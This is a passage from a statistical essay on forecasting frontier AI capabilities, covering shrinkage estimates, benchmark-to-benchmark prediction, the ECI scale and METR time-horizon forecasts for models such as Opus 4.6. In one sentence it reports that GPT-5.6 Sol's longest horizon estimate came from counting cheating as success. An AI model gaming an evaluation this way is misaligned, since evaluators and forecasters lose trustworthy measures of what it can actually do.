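Consonni and Veronese, in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*, show the general result that if the true values follow a proper probability distribution with a finite mean, both conditions hold only when the estimate always equals the true value. Bickel and Blackwell, in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, extend the conflict beyond squared error to other measures of error.

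A forecaster reading a new score doesn't know the model's true capability, so the second kind of unbiasedness is the relevant one. The first kind matters to someone asking how the method would treat a model that really was exceptional. It would report too low a figure for that model, and for the next exceptional one too.

### The break-even point

Even a biased estimate can be closer to the truth than a noisy one. For a model truly d above the line, the expected squared errors are:

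raw estimate: σ²

shrunken estimate: (1 − k)²d² + k²σ²

The first term of the second formula comes from the shortfall and the second from the noise that remains. Setting the two errors equal gives the distance beyond which shrinking does more harm than good:

d = σ√((1 + k)/(1 − k))

Substituting the formula for k turns this into √(2τ² + σ²), so the break-even point is more than 1.41τ from the line. If true departures are normal, at most about 16% of models are far enough from the line for shrinking to make their estimates worse on average. The table gives three cases.

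| Noise | Retained share (k) | Break-even distance | Models estimated worse | Average shortfall for a model 2τ above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = τ/2 | 0.8 | 1.50τ | 13% | 0.4τ |
| σ = τ | 0.5 | 1.73τ | 8% | 1.0τ |
| σ = 2τ | 0.2 | 2.45τ | 1.4% | 1.6τ |

Half of the models whose estimates get worse with shrinking are below the line, so shrinking makes them look better than they are. The shortfall is largest in the last row, but shrinking is still the better choice there for a model 2τ above the line because the raw score is even less reliable.

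Shrinking can add a lot of error for the few models beyond the break-even point. When σ equals τ, it cuts the squared error to a quarter for a model exactly on the line, but multiplies it by 1.25 for a model 2τ above the line and by 2.5 for a model 3τ above.

For Claude Opus 4.6, with a σ of 0.95 doublings and a τ of 0.5, the break-even distance is 1.18 doublings. The trend line puts its horizon at nine hours, so its true horizon would have to exceed about 20 hours for the raw measurement to be the better estimate on average. Under those assumptions, only about 2% of models lie that far from the line in either direction.

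A simulation in the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the same trade-off when the forecaster has to estimate k from the data. It uses ten quantities with a σ of 1 and a target of zero. Nine have true values between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, the James–Stein rule cut the total squared error of the first nine from 9.04 to 6.09. It raised the error of the tenth from 1.08 to 2.04, but the total for all ten still fell.

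### Counting and ranking exceptional models

Shrunken estimates also understate how many models are exceptional, even when each one is the best available estimate of its model. Suppose the distributions are normal, σ equals τ, and a model counts as exceptional if it truly lies more than 2τ above the line. Among 1,000 models, about 23 would be exceptional, but a forecaster would count about two from the shrunken estimates and 79 from the raw scores.

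Statisticians call the narrow spread of shrunken estimates under-dispersion. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) credits Thomas Louis with proving in 1984 that it always occurs in the normal model, and Malay Ghosh with extending the proof to other distributions in 1992. A chart of shrunken estimates will therefore make frontier models look more alike than they are.

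Adding up each model's probability of truly being above a threshold gives the right expected count of models above it. When σ equals τ, a model that scores 3τ above the line has a shrunken estimate of 1.5τ above it and a 24% chance of truly being more than 2τ above. Four such models add about one to the expected count, even though each one's estimate is below 2τ. Morris applied the same logic to Ty Cobb's .400 seasons.

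Another approach is to stretch the estimates until their spread matches that of the true values. In the normal model this means keeping √k of each residual instead of k, or 71% rather than 50% when σ equals τ. The stretched estimates put the correct 2.3% of models beyond 2τ, but only about a third of those models have true values that far out. Their average squared error is 17% higher than that of the ordinary shrunken estimates. A forecaster could use them to chart the whole field, but not to judge one company's new release.

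Shrinking toward a common line doesn't change the order of the models' residuals if every model has the same noise. If the noise differs, the order can change, and which order to use depends on what the ranking is for. In the earlier example of two models that each score one doubling above the line, with a τ of 0.5, the shrunken estimates are 0.50 doublings for the better-measured model and 0.22 for the one measured as poorly as Opus 4.6. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) calculates the chance that one method outranks another by dividing the difference between their estimates by the square root of the sum of their variances and looking up the result in the normal distribution. By this calculation, the better-measured model has a 69% chance of being further above the line, although the two scores are identical.

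Someone looking for dangerous models might want to order them differently, by their chance of being far above the line. A third model, which scores half a doubling above the line with a σ of 0.25, has a shrunken estimate of 0.40 doublings, well above the poorly measured model's 0.22. But its chance of truly being at least a full doubling above the line is about 0.4%, compared with 3.8% for the poorly measured model. In *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) treat ranking units and finding those that exceed a threshold as separate goals.

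Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, proposed a compromise for people who must publish a single set of numbers. Their method first estimates the distribution of true values by averaging the probabilities for all the units. For ten models, it then takes ten evenly spaced percentiles of that distribution, from the 5th to the 95th, and assigns them to the models in order of expected rank. The resulting estimates have about the right spread and a sensible order. However, according to *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009), the method needs numerical calculation and is sensitive to the assumed distributions. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, acknowledge that no single estimate can be optimal for the individual values,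 their ranks and their distribution at once.

### Capping how far a score can move

Efron and Morris proposed a protection for exceptional cases called limited translation. The forecaster shrinks each score as usual but never moves it by more than a fixed number of standard errors. If σ and τ are both two points and the cap is one σ, a score four points above the line moves down by two, as before. A score ten points above the line also moves down by two, instead of the five it would move without the cap.

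In Efron and Morris's baseball data, full shrinkage gives an individual player a worst-case expected squared error 4.60 times that of his raw average. They calculated that capping the shrinkage at 0.68 standard errors cuts this to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the overall reduction in error. With the cap, Roberto Clemente's estimate rises from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he went on to hit.

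But the cap also limits the correction of lucky scores. Frank Howard hit .356 in his first 45 attempts and .276 afterwards. Full shrinkage predicted .281 for him, and the capped version predicted .308. The cap also made the forecast less accurate for Thurman Munson, whose poor start was bad luck. Over all 18 players, the total squared error was about 5.8 with this cap and 5.0 with full shrinkage. A looser cap that preserved 90% of the expected reduction in error lowered the total to 4.5 and predicted .334 for Clemente. We can't tell from one season which cap is best.

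The method does not specify what cap to use. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) compares limited translation with other estimators and rates it among the best, but notes that its user has to trade off good performance near the target against a small maximum error. A cap also has no effect on a model whose score shrinkage moves only a little. Shrinkage moves Opus 4.6 by only a third of its large σ, so neither of these caps would change its estimate.

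### Heavy tails in capability or in noise

The normal model retains the same share of a residual whether it is one point or 20. Very large departures and very large errors are both so rare under a normal distribution that the most plausible explanation of a huge residual always splits it between the two in the same proportion. Under a distribution with heavier tails, which makes extreme values less rare, the retained share varies with the size of the residual.

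How far to shrink an extreme score depends on whether true capabilities or measurement errors have the heavier-tailed distribution. If capabilities sometimes depart very far from the trend line and measurements never go badly wrong, the score is probably real and the forecaster should keep most of its distance from the line. In the reverse case, the score is probably an error and the forecaster should discard most of that distance. *Bayesian robustness modeling using regularly varying distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) credits A. P. Dawid and Anthony O'Hagan with working out in the 1970s the conditions under which one source of information overrides the other.

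The table shows each rule's estimates of departures from the line, in points, on an index where σ and τ are usually two points. In the column for exceptional models, one model in 20 comes from a group whose true departures have a standard deviation of eight points. In the column for bad measurements, one measurement in 20 has a standard error of eight points instead.

| Score above the line | Normal model | Move capped at one σ | Rare exceptional models | Rare bad measurements |
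|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

At four points, the choice hardly matters. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, requires heavy-tailed distributions to give much the same answer as the distributions they replace unless the data and the prior expectation conflict. At ten points, the last two columns are more than seven points apart. Under the assumption of rare bad measurements, a score of ten is even weaker evidence of high capability than a score of eight, because it is more likely to be a bad measurement.

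The last two columns also assume the same distribution of residuals. In both, 95% of residuals come from a distribution with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and 5% come from one with a standard deviation of 8.2. A forecaster with only one score per model therefore couldn't tell which column to use, even with scores for thousands of models. Only repeated or independent measurements can distinguish the two cases, because a real departure from the trend will appear again, while a measurement error usually won't.

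Outlying results in frontier AI have come from both real jumps in capability and measurement errors. OpenAI's o1 really was far above the earlier trend, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's longest horizon estimate came from counting cheating as success. A cautious statistical model allows heavy tails for both capability and measurement error, and the forecaster uses details of the evaluation to judge which one explains a given result.

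Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, tested heavy-tailed distributions of ability on the baseball data. A double-exponential distribution, with moderately heavy tails, limited how far shrinkage could move any player's average, much like Efron and Morris's cap. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are far heavier, the group's influence gradually disappeared as a player's average moved away from it. When the distribution's centre and scale were estimated from the data, the Cauchy version predicted .314 for Clemente and had 5% less total squared error than the normal version. The improvement is modest and again comes from one small data set with a known star. Munson's estimate moved in the wrong direction, from .245 to .238.

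O’Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs of what happens as the conflict between sources grows without bound, and find that these proofs fall far short of covering statistical models as complex as those in everyday use. Tails are also hard to estimate from a short series. If one frontier model in 20 is exceptional, a series of 12 has a 54% chance of containing none, so forecasters have to set the weight on the heavy tail largely by judgement.

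### Choosing the comparison group

A model can also look exceptional because the forecaster has compared it with the wrong models. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes shrinkage as learning from the experience of others and adds the question "Which others?" Its example is the kidney function of 157 healthy volunteers, which declines with age. Shrinking a 55-year-old's score toward the average for all ages would ignore that decline, so the chapter's target is the value a regression line predicts for that age.

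A trend line for frontier models already adjusts for release date. A forecaster can also adjust for other known causes of high scores, such as the computing power used in training. Suppose a model scores six points above the date-only line, but its developer trained it with four times the computing power usual for that date. If earlier models gained two points from each doubling of training compute, the new one should be about four points above the old line. Its residual is then two points rather than six. If compute also explains some of the earlier scatter, τ might fall from 2 to 1.5 points, which lowers the retained share from 0.50 to 0.36. The new estimate is 4.7 points above the date-only line, compared with 3.0 before. It is closer to the model's actual score, even though the forecaster retains less of the residual, because compute accounts for about four of the six points.

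Kou and Yang (2022), in *Optimal Shrinkage Estimation in Heteroscedastic Hierarchical Linear Models*, analyze this kind of estimate when some units are measured with more noise than others. They choose the amount of shrinkage by estimating the total error from the data. They prove that the resulting estimate approaches the best possible in its class as the number of units grows, but frontier forecasters have too few models to count on this.

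Each added cause also adds uncertainty. AI companies often keep training compute secret. Compute and scores have also both risen over time, so a short series can't easily separate the effect of compute from that of the date. If the gain of two points per doubling had a standard error of one point, the prediction for a model with two extra doublings would have a standard error of two points from this alone. Adding that variance to τ² would raise the retained share to 0.61 and the estimate to 5.2 points.

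A new tier is harder still, because it has no earlier members to use in estimating its normal level. Mowshowitz argues that Claude Mythos Preview's size made its score unsurprising. His argument is a reason to expect some departure from the line, but it includes no figure for how much. A forecaster who creates a new tier after seeing a high score can explain away any residual. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down, before the score arrives, what would count as a new tier and how far above the line they expect its score to be.

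The comparison group matters most for a developer with a lasting lead. If one company's models are always 2τ above the industry line and σ equals τ, shrinking them toward that line makes the estimates too low by τ on average. These errors don't cancel out over time because they are all in the same direction. Shrinking toward the company's own trend removes the bias but leaves fewer models for estimating the line.

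### When underestimating costs more

All these methods are designed to give an accurate estimate, but for someone preparing for dangerous capabilities, being caught without safeguards may do much more harm than preparing too early. If each point of underestimation does nine times as much harm as a point of overestimation, acting on the 90th percentile of the forecast minimizes expected harm. More generally, with a ratio of c to 1, the best figure to act on is the quantile c/(c + 1). *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (2015) studies shrinkage when errors are weighted this way and gives a case in which standard ways of setting the amount of shrinkage perform poorly, so a rule tuned for squared error may not suit this purpose.

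If a model scores six points above the line, and σ and τ are both two points, the shrunken estimate is three points above the line with a standard error of 1.4. The 90th percentile is 4.8 points above the line. A safety team could plan for 4.8 and still report 3.0 as its central estimate.

If the team used the raw score as its cautious figure, the safety margin would depend on luck in the measurement rather than on how much harm an error would do. A score six points above the line is at the 98th percentile of this forecast. Had the model scored six points below the line, its raw score would be at the 2nd percentile, and the team would be planning for a weaker model than it almost certainly had. For Opus 4.6, the raw estimate of 12 hours is only at the 77th percentile, and the 90th percentile is about 14 hours.

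When a decision depends on a threshold, the team needs the probability that the model exceeds it as well as a single estimate. Opus 4.6 has a shrunken estimate of 9.6 hours, but on the same assumptions it has about a 5% chance of exceeding a threshold of 16 hours. Precautions would be worthwhile if the harm from being unprepared for such a model were more than about 21 times the burden of taking them.

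Other people use the central estimate, so it should not include this caution. If the safety team published 4.8 points as its best estimate, a second team might add its own margin of 1.8 and plan for 6.6. That is above the 99th percentile, and would make sense only if underestimating were almost 200 times as bad as overestimating. An investor or a statistician estimating the pace of progress would have no use for the margin, and a proper scoring rule would penalise the exaggerated forecast.

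But a high quantile gives no protection if the statistical model behind it is wrong. In the baseball data, the normal models' 80% intervals missed Clemente's later average, while those of the Cauchy versions included it. Pericchi and Perez also found that the normal models scored slightly better on two standard tools for comparing models, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

o1 scored 7.5 ECI points above the best non-reasoning model of that month. If that model's score is the trend and σ and τ are both two points, the normal model puts o1 3.8 points above the trend, with a 99th percentile of 7.0, still below its score. If one model in 20 can come from the exceptional group in the earlier table, even the 95th percentile is 8.9 points. Allowing for an unfamiliar kind of model would have given a safety team more protection than choosing a higher quantile from the normal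 model.

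## Predicting one benchmark from others

A trend line predicts a new model's score from its release date. Once the model has scores on a few benchmarks, those scores usually predict its result on another benchmark better than the date does. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (one model at one reasoning setting each) that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work. When Zhu predicted each of those four from release timing and scale alone, the typical error was 0.74 standard deviations. A plain average of the other eleven benchmarks reduced the error to 0.47.

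A forecaster can predict a model's score this way before the model takes the test, when there is no score to shrink. After the test, the forecaster can shrink the score toward this prediction instead of toward the trend line.

### How the ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

The ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They predict the share of a benchmark that a model gets right from three numbers:

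score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's discrimination, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high when the tasks are about equally hard and low when they range from easy to very hard.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 on the ECI scale and an α of 0.1 per point. A model at 150 scores 50% and one at 155 scores 62%, while a model at 180 scores 95% and one at 185 scores 97%. An error of five points in a strong model's capability therefore hardly affects its predicted score. But a small error in a strong model's score greatly affects the capability estimated from it. A score that is wrong by three percentage points shifts the estimated capability by about 1.2 points if the model scored 50%, and by five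 to ten points if it scored 95%. Testing specialists plot the precision of such estimates as an item information curve, as the discussion of *A benchmark is a sensor* explains.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The data don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and α is reduced to match. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its discrimination to 1. The public index uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to fix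 its scale instead. Epoch AI now estimates the same quantities with a Bayesian model, which also gives the uncertainty in each estimate.

To predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken, a forecaster puts the model's capability into the equation along with the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination. Those last two numbers must come from other models' results, so the method can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has tried. It is also unreliable when every model so far has scored near zero. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which would make forecasts of later scores too low.

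The equation explains 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to these same scores, so its forecasts of new scores would probably be less accurate.

### How much a single score leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully represent a model's capabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their equation predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse.

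Zhu tested how much such differences matter. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the twelve benchmarks had in common, and the standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only that one. But representing each model by three factors predicted the professional-work benchmarks slightly better than a plain average did. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, and the share of variation explained rose from 77% to 81%. The other eight benchmarks showed a similar gain. The plain average did better with forecasting methods built from decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

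A forecaster can therefore start with a single score and expect a small improvement from adding more. Studies that Zhu reviews report between one and eight factors, partly because they use different rules for counting them. The general factor is strong partly because newer models do better on almost everything. Release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. If the drop is real, a general score is a weaker guide to differences between models released in the same month than to differences between generations.

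Predicting from one benchmark instead of many is much less accurate. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores for 34 models, mostly as their developers reported them, and fitted a straight line between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score

The correlation is 0.72, but a 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 percentage points on either side of the line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so the line predicts 87.8% on GPQA Diamond, with an interval from about 72% to 104%, although scores can't exceed 100%. The actual score was 91.3%. Amin also predicted each company's models from a line fitted only to its competitors' models. The average error was 6.5 points for OpenAI and 12.4 for Anthropic, whose models tend to be stronger at coding than at science.

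Such a loose prediction adds little once the model has taken the test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 90% has a standard error of about two points, while the scatter around Amin's line is about eight points. The shrinkage formula therefore keeps 93% of the distance from the line, moving Opus 4.6 from 91.3% to 91.1%. Predictions from other benchmarks add more when the direct measurement is poor, as it is for the time horizons of the strongest models.

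### From release date to benchmark in two steps

The equation needs a model's capability, which is unknown for a model that doesn't exist yet. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore started by forecasting capability. They fitted a straight line to a general score for models that were the best available when released, and extended it to a future date. They then converted the forecast into a benchmark score with a sigmoid like the one in the ECI equation. They fitted the sigmoid to all their models, assuming that general and benchmark scores are related in the same way for frontier models as for weaker ones.

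They compared two general scores. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. Each score was predicted from either release date or training compute, which made four two-step methods. Two simpler methods fitted the sigmoid directly to date or compute.

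Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six on 38 models and six benchmarks. Like Epoch AI, they used an expanding window, adding the models in four equal groups by release date. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for frontier models.

| General score used | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
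| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting from release date through PC-1 did best, but the researchers used Chatbot Arena ratings for their forecasts because nearly every public frontier model had a rating, while many lacked the benchmark results needed for PC-1. The differences in the table are uncertain, since few models were at the frontier and some test periods covered only two months.

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. They made separate predictions for a simple agent program, which lets a model run commands and edit files, and for the best published programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple program and 62% with the best public one. They predicted that these scores would rise to 54% and 87%, respectively, for the models of January 2026. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, they predicted 55%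 and 66%. On RE-Bench they predicted 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

In Amin's data, which include models released up to March 2026, the highest SWE-bench Verified score is about 81%. The 87% forecast was therefore at least six points too high, a smaller error than the 9.5 points typical of the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned of the opposite error, that they might be too cautious, because almost all their data came from before reasoning models. They had expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, so a delay of several months was well within their stated uncertainty.

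The 54% forecast is harder to check, because companies report results from much better agent programs than the simple one. METR's later horizon tests count attempts at RE-Bench tasks as passes or failures, so their results can't be compared directly with the predicted 0.73.

### The February 2026 forecast for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex almost immediately afterwards. METR's tests take time, so one forecaster tried to predict both models' 50% time horizons from the benchmark scores the companies had published. Before starting, the forecaster asked followers on Twitter for their predictions, which averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex.

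The forecaster rebuilt a version of the ECI from ten difficult benchmarks, including four newer ones that the two companies had reported. The forecaster then regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on this general score, using the eight models released after o3 in 2025 that METR had measured and giving the strongest up to twice as much weight.

The two companies had published scores for Opus on four of the ten benchmarks and for Codex on three. The only benchmark in common was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, where Codex scored slightly higher, 65% to 63%. But Opus had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that was the hardest benchmark according to the fit. Largely because of that score, the regression's estimate for Opus was far above the crowd's 7.9 hours, while its estimate for Codex matched the crowd's.

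The forecaster didn't believe the regression's result for Opus. Companies tend to publish the benchmarks their models do best on, and Anthropic had reported ARC-AGI-2 but not SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test. OpenAI might have selected its results too. In the eight earlier cases, Anthropic's models had also tended to score slightly below the regression's predictions, while several of OpenAI's had scored above them. The forecaster guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

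| Model | Crowd | Forecaster | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 h | 8.7 h | about 14.5 h at first, later 12 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 h | 8.25 h | about 6.5 h |

METR's figure for Codex comes from Aigazine, an online news site. The forecaster's guesses were closer than the crowd's for both models, but they were too low for Opus and too high for Codex. The forecaster had expected the two horizons to be close, but METR's estimate for Opus was about twice its estimate for Codex. The companies' past records were also misleading, since this time Anthropic's model beat the guess and OpenAI's fell short. Eight models from several companies were too few to establish a lasting difference between developers.

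On 20 February the forecaster added the scores of Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had many published results, and refitted everything. Gemini did so well on ARC-AGI-2 that the benchmark's estimated difficulty fell, while SWE-Bench Pro's rose. In the ECI equation, lowering a benchmark's difficulty by five points also lowers the capability implied by any given score on it by five points. Opus's estimate therefore fell relative to Codex's, although neither model's scores had changed, and Codex came out slightly ahead. The regression gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a horizon of 11 hours, but the forecaster expected less because the previous Gemini model's horizon had been 18.5% below its fitted value.

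The refit supports the forecaster's caution. The high estimate for Opus had depended on the difficulty of one benchmark, and results from a single new model were enough to change it. Reporting the first estimate with only the regression's error range would have left out this uncertainty. The concern about selective publication was also reasonable, and it calls for a different correction from ordinary shrinkage. Selection makes a company's average reported score too high, so the estimate should come down even if each score is precise.

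METR's first result, 14.5 hours, counts against discounting so heavily, because it was well above the guess and in the direction of the regression's original forecast. The refitted model, which had more data, put Opus and Codex in the wrong order. But the interval around METR's estimate for Opus easily includes 8.7 hours, and some of METR's alternative fits put the horizon close to eight. If those fits are more accurate, the guess was very good. One imprecise result isn't enough to show whether the forecaster discounted too much.

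METR's measurement of 12 hours can still be combined with the forecast. If the forecaster trusted the guess of 8.7 hours to within half a doubling, then with a measurement noise of 0.95 doublings, METR's result would raise the estimate to about 9.3 hours. The earlier calculation, which shrank the measurement toward the trend line, gave 9.6 hours.

### Models stronger than any in the data

Frontier forecasts usually concern models more capable than those used to fit the method. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested this case for methods that estimate a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to a small part of it. These methods use older models' results to choose informative questions, then to estimate how answers to those questions relate to the full score.

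In the ordinary test, Bowyer and colleagues fitted each method to 30 models that covered the whole range of ability and predicted the scores of other models from a tenth of the questions. In a harder version, they drew the 30 models only from the weakest half or the weakest 70% and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks.

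| Method | Fitted to the full range | Fitted to the weakest 70% | Fitted to the weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected questions with kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Item response theory | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Representative questions with a weighted average | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The regression method in the first row was the best in ordinary use but among the worst for stronger models. For those models, every method except AIPW did worse than simply averaging the model's results on a random tenth of the questions, which uses no information from other models.

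Part of the trouble is that ridge regression penalises large coefficients, a form of shrinkage that pulls predictions toward the average of the models used in the fit. Bowyer and colleagues found that even in the ordinary test it gave the weakest models too high a score and the strongest too low a score. That average is a poor target when the new model is stronger than every model in the data. The errors fit this explanation. When errors are scattered around zero, the average error is about 80% of the root mean square error, as it was in the ordinary test. For the stronger models it was 93%, which suggests that most predictions missed by a similar amount.

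AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, starts from a random sample and uses older models only to correct for its difficulty. A regression on the older models' results predicts how the new model will do on every question. The estimate is then:

score on the sample + (share of questions not asked) × (predicted average on the rest − predicted average on the sample)

Suppose a model gets 80% on a random tenth of the questions, and the regression predicts 76% for those questions and 74% for the rest. The sample was slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 80 + 0.9 × (74 − 76) = 78.2%. If the regression underestimates the model by the same amount on every question, the error cancels out, because the formula uses only the difference between the two predictions.

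This protection reduces accuracy when the new model resembles the old ones. AIPW's error was then 3.0 points, compared with 1.9 for the best method, though still lower than the plain random sample's. For stronger models, AIPW beat the random sample by a margin small enough to be chance. Predicting scores for an unfamiliar family of models was much less of a problem than predicting them for stronger models. When Bowyer and colleagues left out an entire family and then predicted its scores, the error of the best regression method hardly changed.

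AIPW needs answers to a random sample of a test's questions, so it can't forecast a model's score on a test the model hasn't started. But for an expensive benchmark, running a tenth of the tasks on a new frontier model would be safer than relying entirely on relationships learned from weaker models. The February forecast had no such sample, so the regression had to extrapolate from only eight earlier models.

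### Converting ECI points into a time horizon

When METR hasn't tested a model, forecasters often estimate its time horizon from its ECI score, using the rule that the horizon doubles with about every five points. Epoch AI, which published the rule, cautions that the ECI's linear scale does not guarantee that other quantities rise linearly with it.

Ho and colleagues' paper shows where a rule like this comes from. They fitted a line between estimated capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon, using about 60% of the models with both figures, and checked it on the rest:

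horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The line explained 85% of the variation. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data to fit a line to each one separately, and those lines explained a median of 62%. In the formula, the horizon doubles each time C rises by 0.188. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and this difference of 0.84 corresponds to 20 points on the public ECI. One doubling is therefore about 4.5 ECI points, close to the rule of five.

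The rule predates METR's second task suite. In Costa's comparison, each doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, which would lower the rule to roughly four points per doubling. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 167 is 17 points above GPT-5's, and GPT-5 has a horizon of 3.6 hours on the new suite. The original rule gives Astra a horizon of about 38 hours, and the adjusted one gives 61. Both estimates are far above the new suite's 16-hour limit.

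Ho and colleagues also used their formula for a longer forecast, to October 2028. Capability at the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). They extended this trend to about 4.4 units and reported a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30). The central figure is hard to reproduce, because their formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks of nonstop work or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. The upper end of the horizon interval is about 11 times the lower, almost exactly the ratio that three years of growth at the fastest and slowest rates would produce. The interval therefore seems to leave out any error in converting capability to horizon, although that conversion has to hold far beyond the models in the fit.

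Some forecasters apply the five-point rule to the 80% horizon. If every model's success falls with task length at the same rate, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is constant, so the same rule works for both. If newer models' success falls more gradually, their 80% horizons will grow more slowly than their 50% horizons, and a five-point gain will correspond to less than a doubling of the 80% horizon.

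### Horizons on the companies' own tasks

Even an accurate conversion only predicts performance on METR's tasks. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compared such predictions with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from ECI scores were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

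Gaps of that size are more than five doublings. By the rule of five ECI points per doubling, that is at least 25 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Naam adjusts OpenAI's reported figure upward. Some of the failures may have occurred because the tasks were ambiguous or impossible, or because the AI's software tools broke down. Naam says uncertainty about these adjustments does not change the main conclusions much.

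But an 80% horizon can be very sensitive to such failures. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes on METR's tasks. If 10% of tasks were impossible regardless of length, the model would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop to 22 minutes. If 15% were impossible, it would drop to seven minutes. Removing the impossible tasks from the data would restore the 70 minutes, so the measured horizon depends heavily on how accurately anyone can identify them.

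The two kinds of horizon also measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. If researchers at OpenAI and Google judge a task's length by how long it would take them, this could account for as much as a factor of ten. Even the full factor would leave gaps of about three and four times unexplained. Naam attributes the shortfall to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to exclude because they favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* had both expected some gap of this kind.

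Dividing the converted figure by 33 would correct the five-point rule for later models only if the gap stayed constant. Naam reports, however, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. If that continues, five ECI points correspond to less than one doubling on real research tasks, and the divisor has to grow over time. Four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, and researchers may give a model harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. For now, the five-point rule is best for predicting what METR would measure, and a forecast of how AI will perform inside a company should start from that company's own records.

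## Telling noise from a jump or a faster trend

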